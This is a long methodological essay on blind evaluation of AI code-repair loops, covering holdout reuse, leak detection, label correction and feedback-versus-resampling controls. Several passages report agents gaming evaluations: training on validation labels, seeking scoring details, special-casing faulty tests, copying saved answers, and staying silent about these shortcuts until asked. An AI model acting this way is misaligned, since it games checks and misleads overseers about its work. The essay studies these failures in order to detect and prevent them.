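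The experiment used 10,000 visible cases and 10,000 holdout cases with random labels, so no program could be expected to score above 50% on fresh data. A simulated analyst picked the 500 variables that seemed to predict the labels best, kept only those that looked useful in both sets, and combined them into a program. That program scored over 63% on the holdout but 50% on fresh data. When the analyst could reach the holdout only through Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared. In a second experiment, where 20 variables did carry some information, the analyst still found a good program using Thresholdout.

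In theory, Thresholdout can answer a huge number of questions if few of the programs overfit, but the proof requires impractically many holdout cases. Its formula gives almost 14 million to guarantee answers within ten points for 100 programs, of which up to ten may overfit. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the formula's settings for direct use, and chose much looser ones for the experiment. Thresholdout is still a sensible precaution for a benchmark of a few hundred programming tasks, but the proof provides no useful guarantee at that size.

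### What happened in real contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) used 120 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, to test whether reusing a test set inflates scores as quickly as the worst case allows. If it did, years of leaderboards would be unreliable. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and the private part decides the final ranking.

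Public and private scores generally agreed closely, and when the best submissions did overfit, the gap was usually less than one percentage point. The largest contest examined in detail had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test cases. If each submission had revealed one bit about those cases, the upper bound on score inflation would have been 22 percentage points. In fact, public and private accuracy were nearly the same, even among the top tenth of submissions.

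The exceptions had small or badly divided test sets. One contest had only 90 public cases. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so the cases were far from independent. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

Researchers also built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Models scored lower on the new images but ranked in almost the same order. Each one-point gain on the old test set came with a gain of more than one point on the new one. If newer models had mainly been fitting the old test images, their gains should have shrunk on the new ones. The lower scores therefore probably have another cause, such as the new images being slightly harder.

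There are two plausible reasons for this resilience. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image models make very similar predictions, so a model is less likely to come out ahead by luck, as in the example of the 50 programs. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder. Neither reason makes reuse safe in every case. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automatic searches for a model's best settings and found that fitting the validation data did no harm in about 60% of them and some harm in the rest.

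### Agents that submit far more often

Coding agents can submit hundreds of programs in a day, often on benchmarks of 500 problems or fewer, such as HumanEval and SWE-Bench Verified. These benchmarks are well below the size at which contests seemed safe from score inflation, so we can't use the contest results to determine whether repeated feedback inflates agents' scores.

The most reassuring evidence comes from Bertran and colleagues, who had Claude-based agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets. The agents could run up to several hundred experiments and received a score on hidden validation data after each one. Their validation scores stayed close to scores on a separate holdout throughout.

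The researchers then replaced the score with one bit, which showed the agent only whether a model had beaten the previous best. The agents did as well as before or slightly better on all eight datasets. On the five classification datasets, the two scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, within the limits set by a refined version of the bound. Those limits stay tight because most answers are "no". With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers, which amount to 24 bits instead of 50. These results suggest that a repair loop may not need exact scores either, although the validation sets had at least 5,000 cases and the agents weren't repairing ordinary programs.

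Results changed when the agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agent had trained its model on the validation examples. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) examines a similar situation, in which a user reports a public score and asks for a better one, up to ten times. Ten exact scores on the 200 public cases carry at most 77 bits of information, but the agent can also open a file that contains every label.

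Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect this kind of overfitting. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the first agent's method in at most 128 tokens, and had it try to reproduce the result. A description that short can convey a sound method but not hundreds of memorised labels. The fresh agent failed to reproduce the result at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

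Some apparent overfitting may come from unreliable measurement. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 30 Kaggle contests and measured the share of human entries they beat. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, they beat an average of 56.8% of entries after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. With fixed validation data, hidden labels and outside scoring, the average rose from 71.8% to 76.0%. Choosing the final program with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with unseen data, which suggests the agents had not closely fitted the search data. The researchers attribute the earlier decline to lucky splits and scoring bugs, but warn that true overfitting may still appear with more computation.

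The evidence on programming is less comforting. SpecBench had already found that longer searches did not reliably narrow the gap between visible and held-out scores. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep a collection of programs, modify the promising ones and use the scores to decide what to try next. For 30 runs of 100 rounds each, on ten problems from the contest site AtCoder, the researchers rescored the programs that had set new public records, this time on the private tests.

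| Change from the starting program to the best public one | Runs |
|---|---|
| Public and private scores both rose | 9 |
| Public score rose, private score fell | 9 |
| Private score did not move | 12 |

Six of the nine falls were between 1 and 69 of the site's rating points and may be little more than noise. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. On one problem, the system OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private points while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610. Both had improved their public scores, so someone who saw only those scores would have counted both runs as successes. Thirty runs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

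## Setting up a blind evaluation step by step

Suppose the archive's staff have labelled 400 lines of notes with the correct dates and want a blind score for a repair loop that writes the date function. They could divide the lines like this:

| Part | Lines | Who may see the labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference examples | 16 | writer, critic and developer | examples and visible tests |
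| Development data | 84 | developer | choosing prompts and settings |
| Held-out tests | 300 | scorer | one final score |

### The procedure

1. Split the lines before anyone writes code. Draw the 300 held-out lines at random first, then pick 16 varied reference examples from the other 100, so that the choice uses no held-out labels. Keep lines from the same letter in the same part, because a program that can read one of them can probably read the rest.

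2. Store the held-out lines where the models and their tools can't reach them, and delete stray copies. CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards institute NIST, runs its coding evaluations fully offline. CAISI also lists Git histories among the things to remove because they can reveal solutions. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran coding agents in containers without network access and ran the hidden tests on a copy of the files taken after each container had stopped.

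3. Write the scorer and decide how it treats crashes and unreadable output. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop that rewrote the instructions of a model that rated code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the model's replies became unreadable. The scorer silently recorded a 3 each time, which was closer to the human ratings than the model's real scores had been, so the loop chose the broken instructions as the best version.

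4. Choose the prompts, the round limit and the stopping rule on the development data. The rule might be to stop when all 16 examples pass and the critic finds no fault, or after four rounds. Agichtein and colleagues applied the same principle to whole collections, with separate ones for development, piloting and testing.

5. Record the settings, including the number of runs and which run's program will count. Ghosh stored a hash of each prompt and rule file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The software refused to start a paid run if the fingerprints didn't match.

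6. Run the loop with the 16 reference examples, then freeze the program.

7. Score the frozen program once. If the system keeps notes between tasks, turn that off first. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes a protocol that fixes the agent's memory during held-out tests and never feeds the results into later updates.

8. Publish every run, including the failures.

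If the program gets 246 of the 300 lines right, it scores 82%. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{300}} \approx 0.044,$$

or 4.4 points. On the 84 development lines, the margin would be 8.4 points. Halving the 4.4 points would take 1,200 held-out lines, so a critic that improves the program by only a point or two could easily go unnoticed.

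The interval applies only to this program. Another run of the same loop would produce a different program, so a claim about the loop needs several runs. Reporting only the best run would bring back selection bias. With five equally good programs that make independent mistakes, that bias would overstate the result here by about 2.6 points.

### When someone wants a second look

A developer disappointed with 82% will want to read the 54 lines that the program got wrong. That is a sensible way to improve the program, but it turns the 300 lines into development data. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) explicitly treats held-out results that guide a revision as feedback and requires a fresh held-out test for the revised system. *AgentEvolver* (2026) adds that giving the parts of the data different names doesn't solve the problem.

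Labeling new lines is the safest option. If the staff expect to need a second test, they can seal two sets of 150 at the start, each with a margin of about 6.3 points.

They can also reuse one set if very little information comes back from it. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, compare each new version with the current one on the same held-out cases and tell the developer only whether to accept it. The method, REUSE, counts the $M$ cases that exactly one of the versions gets right, of which the new version wins $n_+$. If the new version is no better, it should win each of these with a probability of at most one half, so the relevant chance is

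$$P\left(\text{Bin}(M, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge n_+\right).$$

REUSE accepts the new version only if this probability is below a threshold. The threshold gets stricter in later rounds, which keeps the chance of any false acceptance during the whole search below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

Suppose a revision fixes 20 lines and breaks 8, a gain of four points. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, the probability of a result at least this good would be 0.018, low enough to pass a single planned comparison at the 5% level. REUSE reserves part of its 5% for later rounds, so with one candidate it allots 1.25% to the first round. If half of that goes to the accept-or-reject test and half to estimating the size of the gain, the threshold is about 0.6% and the revision fails. With 22 lines fixed and 6 broken, it would pass.

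Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on 200-round searches for a better program to classify forest cover. Under the other methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. REUSE had no false acceptances, and its final programs were within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. But their held-out sets had at least 2,000 cases, and with 300 lines REUSE would reject many real improvements. The staff would also have to choose REUSE before the first scoring, because its guarantee doesn't hold if the developer has already seen the 82%.

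### What the critic may receive

| Field | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Error text | messages from runs on the reference examples, or on inputs that the critic wrote | messages from held-out lines, even with the correct date removed |
| Sample outputs | outputs on the reference examples and on unlabelled lines from outside the held-out set | outputs on held-out lines, especially ones that someone picked because they were wrong |
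| Pass counts | "14 of 16 reference examples pass" | "246 of 300 held-out lines pass", or "better than last time" on those lines |
| Reference solution | worked solutions to other tasks | the correct program for this task, or hints from someone who has read it |
| Earlier scores | reference-example results from earlier rounds | held-out scores of earlier drafts, or a ranking based on them |

Unlabelled lines are useful because a critic can often recognise a bad output without knowing the right one. For example, the repaired date function returned "1034-88-12", which is impossible in any calendar. A critic that saw a similar output for an unlabelled line could find the fault.

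The critic's instructions need the same care as its data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a model judge can repeat the preferred label without assessing the work if it has seen the reference answers. The same can happen if its grading criteria include examples based on the evaluation cases.

A simple safeguard is to build the critic's input from named fields instead of pasting in a log, which could contain anything:

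```python
def critic_input(spec, program, reference_run, unlabelled_run):
    return {
        "specification": spec,
        "program": program,
        "errors": reference_run.errors,
        "reference_results": reference_run.results,
        "unlabelled_outputs": unlabelled_run.outputs,
    }
```

Wahi uses a similar arrangement in a system that repairs prompts. The critic has no tools and receives only the current prompt and the training cases that failed, with their verdicts. After each round, the coordinating agent reads only the overall pass rate on the held-out set, to check for overfitting. The critic never sees the held-out cases, but a strictly blind final score would need another set whose results the coordinator hadn't read.

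### Checking that the blinding held

The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that agents have sought out scoring details during evaluations. Telling an agent not to look at the held-out labels is therefore not enough, and the staff need evidence that it could not access them.

One way to check for leaks is to put a random marker string in every hidden file and search for it in the models' prompts, replies and programs. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, recommend marking everything an agent might read this way, since an honest agent has no reason to come across the string. *AgentFairBench* (2026) attaches a marker to each private test item and searches for near matches as well as exact ones, in case a model changes a character. A match is strong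 evidence of a leak, but finding none proves little, as with the canary in ConvCodeWorld.

A log of file access and tool use can show how a leak happened. The logging software should run outside the agent's environment so the agent can't change the log, and someone has to review it. Ghosh compared two ways of reviewing 55 runs in which an agent had cheated by writing code to fit a faulty test. Fixed rules applied to the log and the changed files flagged 27 of the runs, while a model that read the full record flagged all 55. Each method also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. CAISI found that its reviewer models were more reliable when they had the intended solutions. Giving reviewers the solutions doesn't compromise the blinding if the review happens after the loop ends and nothing from it goes back into the loop.

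The staff can also plant held-out cases to detect whether a program has had access to the labels. They might add five undated notes to the 300 lines, give each a random date as its "correct" answer, and leave them out of the score. A program that returns one of those dates has almost certainly had access to the labels. With yes-or-no labels, a program could match a planted answer by chance, so the staff would need more of these cases.

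Wahi discovered this check by accident. In a set of 47 contract-review cases, one had a faulty answer key that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that could read saved results from earlier runs passed all 47 cases, including the faulty one. After the researchers removed the files and the agents' tools, the score fell to 68.1%. Across six sets of cases, every run with access to the answers scored 100%, while the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. An agent that copied only some of the answers could still avoid detection.

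The last check is to score the program on a fresh test set labelled after the program is frozen, so that those labels can't have leaked into it. If the program scores much lower on the new lines, either the first score was inflated or the new lines are harder. Scoring the loop's first draft on both sets helps to distinguish the two, provided the draft dates from before any possible leak. If the new lines are harder, both programs should score lower on them, whereas a leak during the repairs would mainly inflate the final program's score on the original set. With 100 new lines, chance alone could produce a difference of almost nine points between the two sets, so this check detects only large leaks.

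### When the ground truth is wrong

A wrong label does more damage among the reference examples, where it can change the program, than in the held-out set, where it shifts the score slightly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created programming tasks in which one visible test has a wrong expected output, so a program can pass every test only by violating the specification. Ghosh gave such tasks to three models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60, always by adding a special case or altering a rule to fit the bad test. In 16 of the 55 cheating runs, the agent did this in its first version of the code, before running any tests.

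Those agents had no separate critic, but Wahi reports similar damage in a loop that had one. A bug in the software that converted reviewers' decisions into labels marked some faulty contracts as compliant. When the agent correctly reported that one of these contracts lacked required tax clauses, the scorer counted the report as a false alarm. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which improved the agent's agreement with the labels but made it worse at its job.

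Before the loop starts, two people should label the 16 reference examples independently and settle any differences. The writer and critic also need a way to object to a label. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and report a faulty task, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of software tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Asking for a report at the end also helps. In all 55 of Ghosh's cheating runs, the model disclosed the special case when asked, but Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it before being asked in any of their 52 runs.

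Blinding makes wrong held-out labels easier to find. A program can't have copied a label that neither the writer nor the critic has seen, so when its output differs from the label, either could be wrong. In *Zugwise*, Trippen (2026) compared two independent records of 45 chess games made from the players' handwritten scoresheets. An expert typed one, and a person using a handwriting-recognition program produced the other. The records matched exactly for 34 games. In the other 11, they gave different moves in 13 places, and the original scoresheets supported the expert's record in seven and the program's record in six.

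If the expert's record had been used as the ground truth, those six correct moves would have counted as errors, and tuning the program to "fix" them would have made it worse. In one game, the expert also left out a move by each player. The shortened game was still legal, but every later move was misaligned, so a simple comparison would have marked a run of correct moves as wrong.

### Correcting labels fairly

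Rechecking only the disagreements favours the program. Suppose the staff recheck the 54 lines where the date function's output differs from the label and find that the program was right on 12 of them. Correcting those labels raises the score from 82% to 86%. This kind of recheck can't lower the score, because it skips the 246 lines where the program and the label agree, even though both may be wrong on some of them.

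Medical researchers call this practice *discrepant resolution*. The US Food and Drug Administration advises against it in its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests. According to the guidance, researchers who want an unbiased estimate must also check at least some of the cases on which the two methods agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also reports that the practice gives biased estimates.

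Suppose the staff also recheck a random 60 of the 246 agreed lines and find two on which the program and the label are both wrong. That suggests about eight such lines among the 246. The corrected total is 246 + 12 − 8 = 250, or about 83%. But a sample of 60 is small, and the true number of such lines could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28. With only 300 lines, rechecking them all is better.

The people who recheck the lines shouldn't know the old label or the program's answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares two automatic judges, had people recheck, without seeing the labels, the items that either judge got wrong. They also rechecked a sample of items that both judges got right. The paper presents the corrected accuracy as a test of how much label errors matter and keeps the original accuracy as the main result.

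If the staff are comparing several programs, they should recheck the errors of every program and score them all with the same corrected labels. Rechecking only one program's errors would give it an unfair advantage. Using a model instead of human checkers is risky. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), model judges missed almost all the label errors that a human annotator found in one image benchmark, so the judges' corrections raised the best model's score by only 0.4 points.

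Trippen's comparison does not meet these standards, as the paper acknowledges. Nobody checked the moves on which the two records agreed, and the person who settled the disagreements had also operated the program.

### What blinding costs

Sealing 300 of the 400 lines leaves the loop with fewer examples to learn from. The loss may be small for common formats, since Agichtein and colleagues got most of the benefit of 16 labels from the first four, but it is greater for rare ones. If a date format occurs in one line in 100, 16 random lines have an 85% chance of missing it, compared with 2% for all 400.

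Blinding also makes faults harder to diagnose. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks and prevented tampering, but models could still write code that handled the test inputs as special cases.

Progress is also slower, because each new unbiased score requires fresh labels or a very strict limit on feedback. Small projects may not have enough cases for a useful held-out set. Most of Wahi's held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case could change the score by 12 to 25 points. On the largest set, which had 19 cases, the score rose by 10.5 points, while the training score rose by 11.1. Wahi regards this as the one result in the paper that supports a claim of generalisation, but a gain of 10.5 points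 on 19 cases is only two cases.

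## Separating useful feedback from extra attempts

A loop that writes five programs for a problem has five chances to get one right. If a writer's programs for a typical problem pass 30% of the time, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five independent attempts will pass, even without a critic. A rise from 30% to 83% over five rounds therefore doesn't show that the critique helped.

Most problem sets mix easy and hard problems, which makes the effect of another attempt hard to guess. Suppose a writer faces 100 problems, and a single attempt succeeds 90% of the time on half of them and 10% of the time on the rest. Its first programs solve 50. The 50 failures are mostly hard problems, so a fresh program for each solves only nine more, or 18% of them. If critique and repair also raise the score from 50% to 59%, the critique has done no better than a second attempt without feedback. In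 the next round, fresh programs would solve only 11% of the remaining problems, so the baseline that repair has to beat falls as the loop continues.

### Four controls

Researchers use four comparisons to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of trying again.

| Control | What the writer receives after a failure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling at equal cost | the original prompt again | whether the loop is worth what it costs |
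| Retry without feedback | its failed program and a request to revise it | whether comments add anything to a second look |
| Placebo feedback | feedback in the same form, without the useful content | whether the content matters |
| Stronger critic | comments from a better model or a person | whether the critic's skill limits the loop |

A loop can pass one of these tests and fail another. If seeing the failed program makes the writer worse, good comments may produce better results than placebo comments but worse results than starting from scratch.

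"Equal cost" needs a definition, because a repair usually takes more tokens than a draft. If a program takes 1,000 tokens to write and a critique takes 400, a draft and four repairs take 6,600 tokens, enough for six fresh drafts rather than five. This count excludes the tokens that the models read, which also cost money and are more numerous in a repair prompt.

Resampling and the repair loop must also choose their final program in the same way. In a blind evaluation, each should use the visible tests to choose one program, which is then scored on the held-out tests. Counting resampling as successful whenever any draft passes the held-out tests would in effect let it choose its program using those tests, which the repair loop cannot do.

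### More drafts or more repairs

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repair with resampling for Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The writer produced $n_p$ independent drafts, and each failed draft received $n_r$ repairs, each with its own explanation of the fault. The total number of programs was

$$k = n_p + n_p n_r,$$

and the baseline was $k$ independent drafts. These are GPT-4's results on 300 problems from APPS:

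| First drafts | Repairs per draft | Programs in total | Pass rate relative to resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 10 | 22 | 0.97 |

A ratio of 1.05 would mean, for example, 63% instead of 60%. The rows probably differ because ten drafts are more likely than two to include one that is close to correct. Ten repairs of a draft built on the wrong idea may all keep that idea.

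Gains were hard to predict from a problem's difficulty. GPT-4's repairs passed 28.8% of the time on introductory problems and 8.6% on competition problems. But fresh drafts also pass more often on easy problems, so a high repair rate doesn't mean repair is the better choice. Counting tokens instead of programs gave the same overall pattern, though repair looked somewhat less useful when the attempts ran one after another.

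The study used the full test set for both feedback and scoring. Both methods could stop at a passing program, but only the repairing model saw failing inputs with their expected outputs, and it could fit its code to them. The 1.05 may therefore overstate the gain from repair without ground truth. The 0.97 is more convincing, because repair did worse despite this advantage.

Olausson and colleagues also tried stronger critics. When Code Llama wrote the programs on HumanEval, 9.1% of repairs passed if it explained the faults in its own code, 20.1% if GPT-3.5 explained them and 39.3% if GPT-4 did. With the stronger critics, repair also beat sampling the same number of programs from Code Llama alone. That baseline is too easy for deciding how to spend money, because a user who can pay for GPT-4's comments could have GPT-4 write the program. In newer experiments by Tao and colleagues, the repairing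 model also did better with tests from a stronger model.

GPT-4 repaired its failed programs more often when humans explained the faults than when it explained them itself. Sixteen participants, nearly all graduate students, explained the faults in 40 of these programs. Each program got two human explanations and two from GPT-4, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs with each explanation. Repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time with human explanations and 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's own. On the few competition problems, the rates were 14.7% and 3.7%.

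The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. People also said when they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. The participants could see GPT-4's explanations while they worked, so the result applies to people who could build on the model's attempt or reject it.

### Retrying with and without comments

Cupiał and colleagues paired "student" models with "teachers" and included a retry control. In this control, after a wrong answer, the student saw its earlier attempt and a request for a corrected solution, but no comments. The table gives their results on Codeforces problems, averaged over 13 students with up to ten attempts each.

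| Feedback after each failure | Gain over the first attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | 52.8% |
| From the student itself | 23.8 points | 57.0% |
| From the best teacher for that student | 35.1 points | 68.7% |

Retrying without any feedback produced half of the gain seen with the best teacher. Self-feedback added six points to the gain but only 4.2 to the final score, because first-attempt scores differed slightly between the runs. Self-feedback made the three small Llama models worse. For example, Llama 8B solved 14.5% of the problems by retrying alone, 12.5% with its own feedback and 45.9% with feedback from its best teacher.

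The last row of the table is a generous estimate of the gain from outside feedback. The researchers picked each student's best teacher by the final scores, so a little of its lead is luck. The average gain across all teachers was 27.2 points. On Codeforces, the teachers also received details of a failed scoring test, which the student retrying alone did not, so some of the gain credited to the teacher comes from those details. A teacher that can solve the problem may also explain the solution, which would help the student even if the teacher were not good at finding faults.

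The writer's identity explained 82.7% of the variation in gains between writer-critic pairs on Codeforces, and the critic's explained 9.7%. These percentages depend on which models were tested. The writers ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, and some solved so many problems at first that they had little left to gain. The choice of critic can still matter a great deal, because people building a repair loop have often already chosen the writer. For a given writer, the best critic led to a final score 16.3 points higher on average than the worst.

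### When the failed program gets in the way

The retry control leaves the failed program in the prompt, which can be worse than starting again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, measured the effect with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python problems with many more tests than the original MBPP. Each model had up to eight retries. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

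| Model size | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Failed program and "incorrect" | Failed program and test output | The same, with a written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, test output seems to add 12.2 points compared with a single attempt, but it lowers the score by 6.1 points compared with fresh attempts. At no model size was real test output significantly better than a placebo, which was a bare notice that the program was incorrect. The feedback came from the same tests used for scoring, so any leak would have favoured the feedback methods, which still did worse than fresh attempts.

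Verma attributes the loss to *anchoring*, the tendency to make small edits to a program that needs a different approach. When the models could see their failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Adding solved programs from other tasks to the prompt had no measurable effect, so prompt length alone is an unlikely cause. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) also found that multi-turn generation is sometimes worse than independent sampling at an equal budget because the programs are less varied.

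The penalty for seeing the failed program was smaller in models with better first attempts. It was 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of the problems on the first attempt and 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. This trend is based on six model configurations, but it suggests that anchoring should do less harm to today's much stronger code-writing models.

A second experiment suggests a larger role for the content of feedback. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) examined 290 pairs of a task and a small model (at most 1.5 billion parameters) in which eight earlier programs had all failed. Each model got four more attempts, and an attempt succeeded only if it passed both visible and hidden tests.

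| What the model received | Successes out of 290 |
|---|---|
| The original prompt only | 26 |
| Its failed program and facts from running it | 26 |
| The facts without the program | 15 |
| Its failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

The generic bullet points were a placebo with the same layout as the facts. Real facts beat them by 15 cases, which is unlikely to be chance, although the difference went the other way in a separate sample of 60. But the facts only made up for the harm of showing the failed program, and the result was no better than fresh attempts. İşcan warns that this tie doesn't prove the two methods equivalent.

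### A placebo for test results

A critic that writes tests can also get better results just by writing more of them. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen models write tests for contest problems and measured the share of real faulty submissions that the tests rejected. They used half of each problem's faulty submissions to select tests and the other half to score them, then swapped the halves.

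The models were poor at predicting correct outputs. For 114 problems not used during development, the researchers ran three accepted programs on each generated input. When all three programs produced the same output, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had predicted it 27.79% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 50.12% of the time.

A common remedy is to discard the model's expected output and use the output of one accepted program instead. This fails when the input is invalid. Suppose a problem's inputs always contain at least one number, but a model writes a test with none. The accepted program might print zero while others crash, and the test would seem to expose bugs in them, even though a correct program doesn't have to handle that input.

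The researchers examined a method that took each model's first inputs and added six altered versions. With one reference program, this seemed to raise the share of faulty programs caught by 10.58 to 13.38 percentage points. They then ran the selected tests on the other accepted programs and removed every test on which the programs disagreed. The remaining change was between −1.47 and +2.18 points, so relying on one reference had inflated the gain by 9.46 to 14.85 points. Two doctoral students reviewed a sample of the removed inputs, and both judged about 94% of them invalid and about 4% valid, so this step also removed a few valid tests.

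Inputs from three independent requests to the model beat the altered inputs by 6.01 to 18.83 points. Both methods had the same total number of candidate inputs, but resampling called the model three times and the other method called it once.

In a separate experiment, the models wrote tests over three rounds, with feedback between rounds. The feedback listed the earlier inputs, the ID numbers of the faulty programs each input had caught, and the ID numbers of those still uncaught. A placebo version of the feedback used the same prompt template, number of rounds and length of history. It also kept the total number of faulty programs caught and the two highest counts for a single input, but shuffled which inputs had caught which programs. The placebo therefore still showed roughly how well the model was doing, but not which inputs had worked against which faults.

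| Model and tasks | Independent requests | Placebo | Real feedback | Real minus placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 114 tasks | 23.63% | 17.38% | 17.51% | +0.13 (−1.56 to 1.80) |
| Qwen3.5, 114 tasks | 21.18% | 24.42% | 23.92% | −0.50 (−2.13 to 1.08) |
| Qwen2.5, 138 new tasks | 42.42% | 31.03% | 33.01% | +1.99 (0.08 to 3.88) |
| Qwen3.5, 138 new tasks | 49.91% | 54.37% | 54.66% | +0.28 (−1.41 to 2.03) |

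The older model did worse with feedback and the newer one did better, but the placebo had almost the same effects, so most of the change came from the multi-round format or the rough progress report. Without the placebo column, the feedback would appear to have caused these changes. The older model had trouble with the format itself. On the first set of tasks, only about a quarter of its later-round replies were readable as tests.

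Liang and colleagues still call the value of the detailed feedback unresolved. They designed the placebo after seeing the first real-feedback results on the 114 tasks. For the new tasks, they had planned to require 20 faulty programs per problem, but lowered this to 18 before running the models because too few problems qualified. They had also decided in advance to count real and placebo feedback as equivalent only if the whole interval for the difference lay within two points of zero, and to count the benefit as worthwhile only if the whole interval lay above two points. Neither interval on the new tasks met either condition, though Qwen3.5 missed equivalence by only 0.03 points. When they matched the number of usable inputs in the real and placebo runs, real feedback's 1.99-point advantage with the older model became a 0.30-point deficit.

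The models in this experiment also received little feedback. They never saw the faulty programs, their outputs or any error messages, so the result is only weak evidence about critics that explain why a program failed.

### When repair should beat resampling

After a failure, let $r$ be the chance that a repair works and $q$ the chance that a fresh draft solves the same problem. If these cost $C_r$ and $C_q$, repair is the better next step when

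$$\frac{r}{C_r} > \frac{q}{C_q}.$$

A repair that uses 1,400 tokens and succeeds 20% of the time has about the same success rate per token as a new draft that uses 1,000 tokens and succeeds 14% of the time. This comparison covers only the next attempt, but it favours repair when the program is nearly right, the error reveals something new, or a replacement draft would take many tokens.

The archive's first date function was nearly right and needed only two small changes. The example it failed also showed that the archive puts the day first. Fresh drafts might all have put the month first, so resampling would have repeated the mistake. If the first draft had used a method that could not work, it would have been a poor starting point for repair. Making several drafts before repairing any of them, as in the better GPT-4 arrangement, improves the chance of finding one worth repairing.

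Running code can reveal a lot when the writer doesn't know the language well. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) limited how often agents could run their programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, two deliberately awkward languages. Claude Opus 4.6 solved many more problems as the limit rose, and 64 in each language with no limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved four in each with no limit and about as many with one, so the information helped only a model that could use it. Extra runs also allow more trial and error, so feedback may not account for all of Opus's gain.

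Agents may learn little from running code when the software is familiar. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well agents fixed bugs from SWE-bench with and without being able to run the project's code. Claude Code fixed 63% without running code and 64% with it. Across 200 tasks, the average difference for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex was 1.25 percentage points, which could be chance. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens when it couldn't run code. The two agents finished more than half of the cases in a single edit. Of their patches that failed the official tests, 81% to 100% had passed the agents' own checks, so in those cases the agents had no error to learn from.

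Training can raise $r$. Gehring and colleagues trained a 70B model to use execution feedback. It solved 40.1% of contest problems with feedback and 30.3% in three independent attempts. GPT-4o, which did not have that training, solved 24.3% with feedback and 25.3% without it.

The evidence on efficiency is mixed for short functions. Arimbur's repair loop roughly matched five independent attempts on HumanEval while using 11% to 54% fewer tokens. In Verma's experiment, resampling was more efficient at every model size, partly because it succeeded sooner and then stopped. A repair prompt for a short function usually asks for the whole program again, so keeping the old draft saves little writing. Repair has a bigger advantage in large projects, provided the agent was looking in the right place. The agent may have taken dozens of steps to find the relevant files, and starting over would repeat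 that search.

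## Why repeated self-critique stops helping

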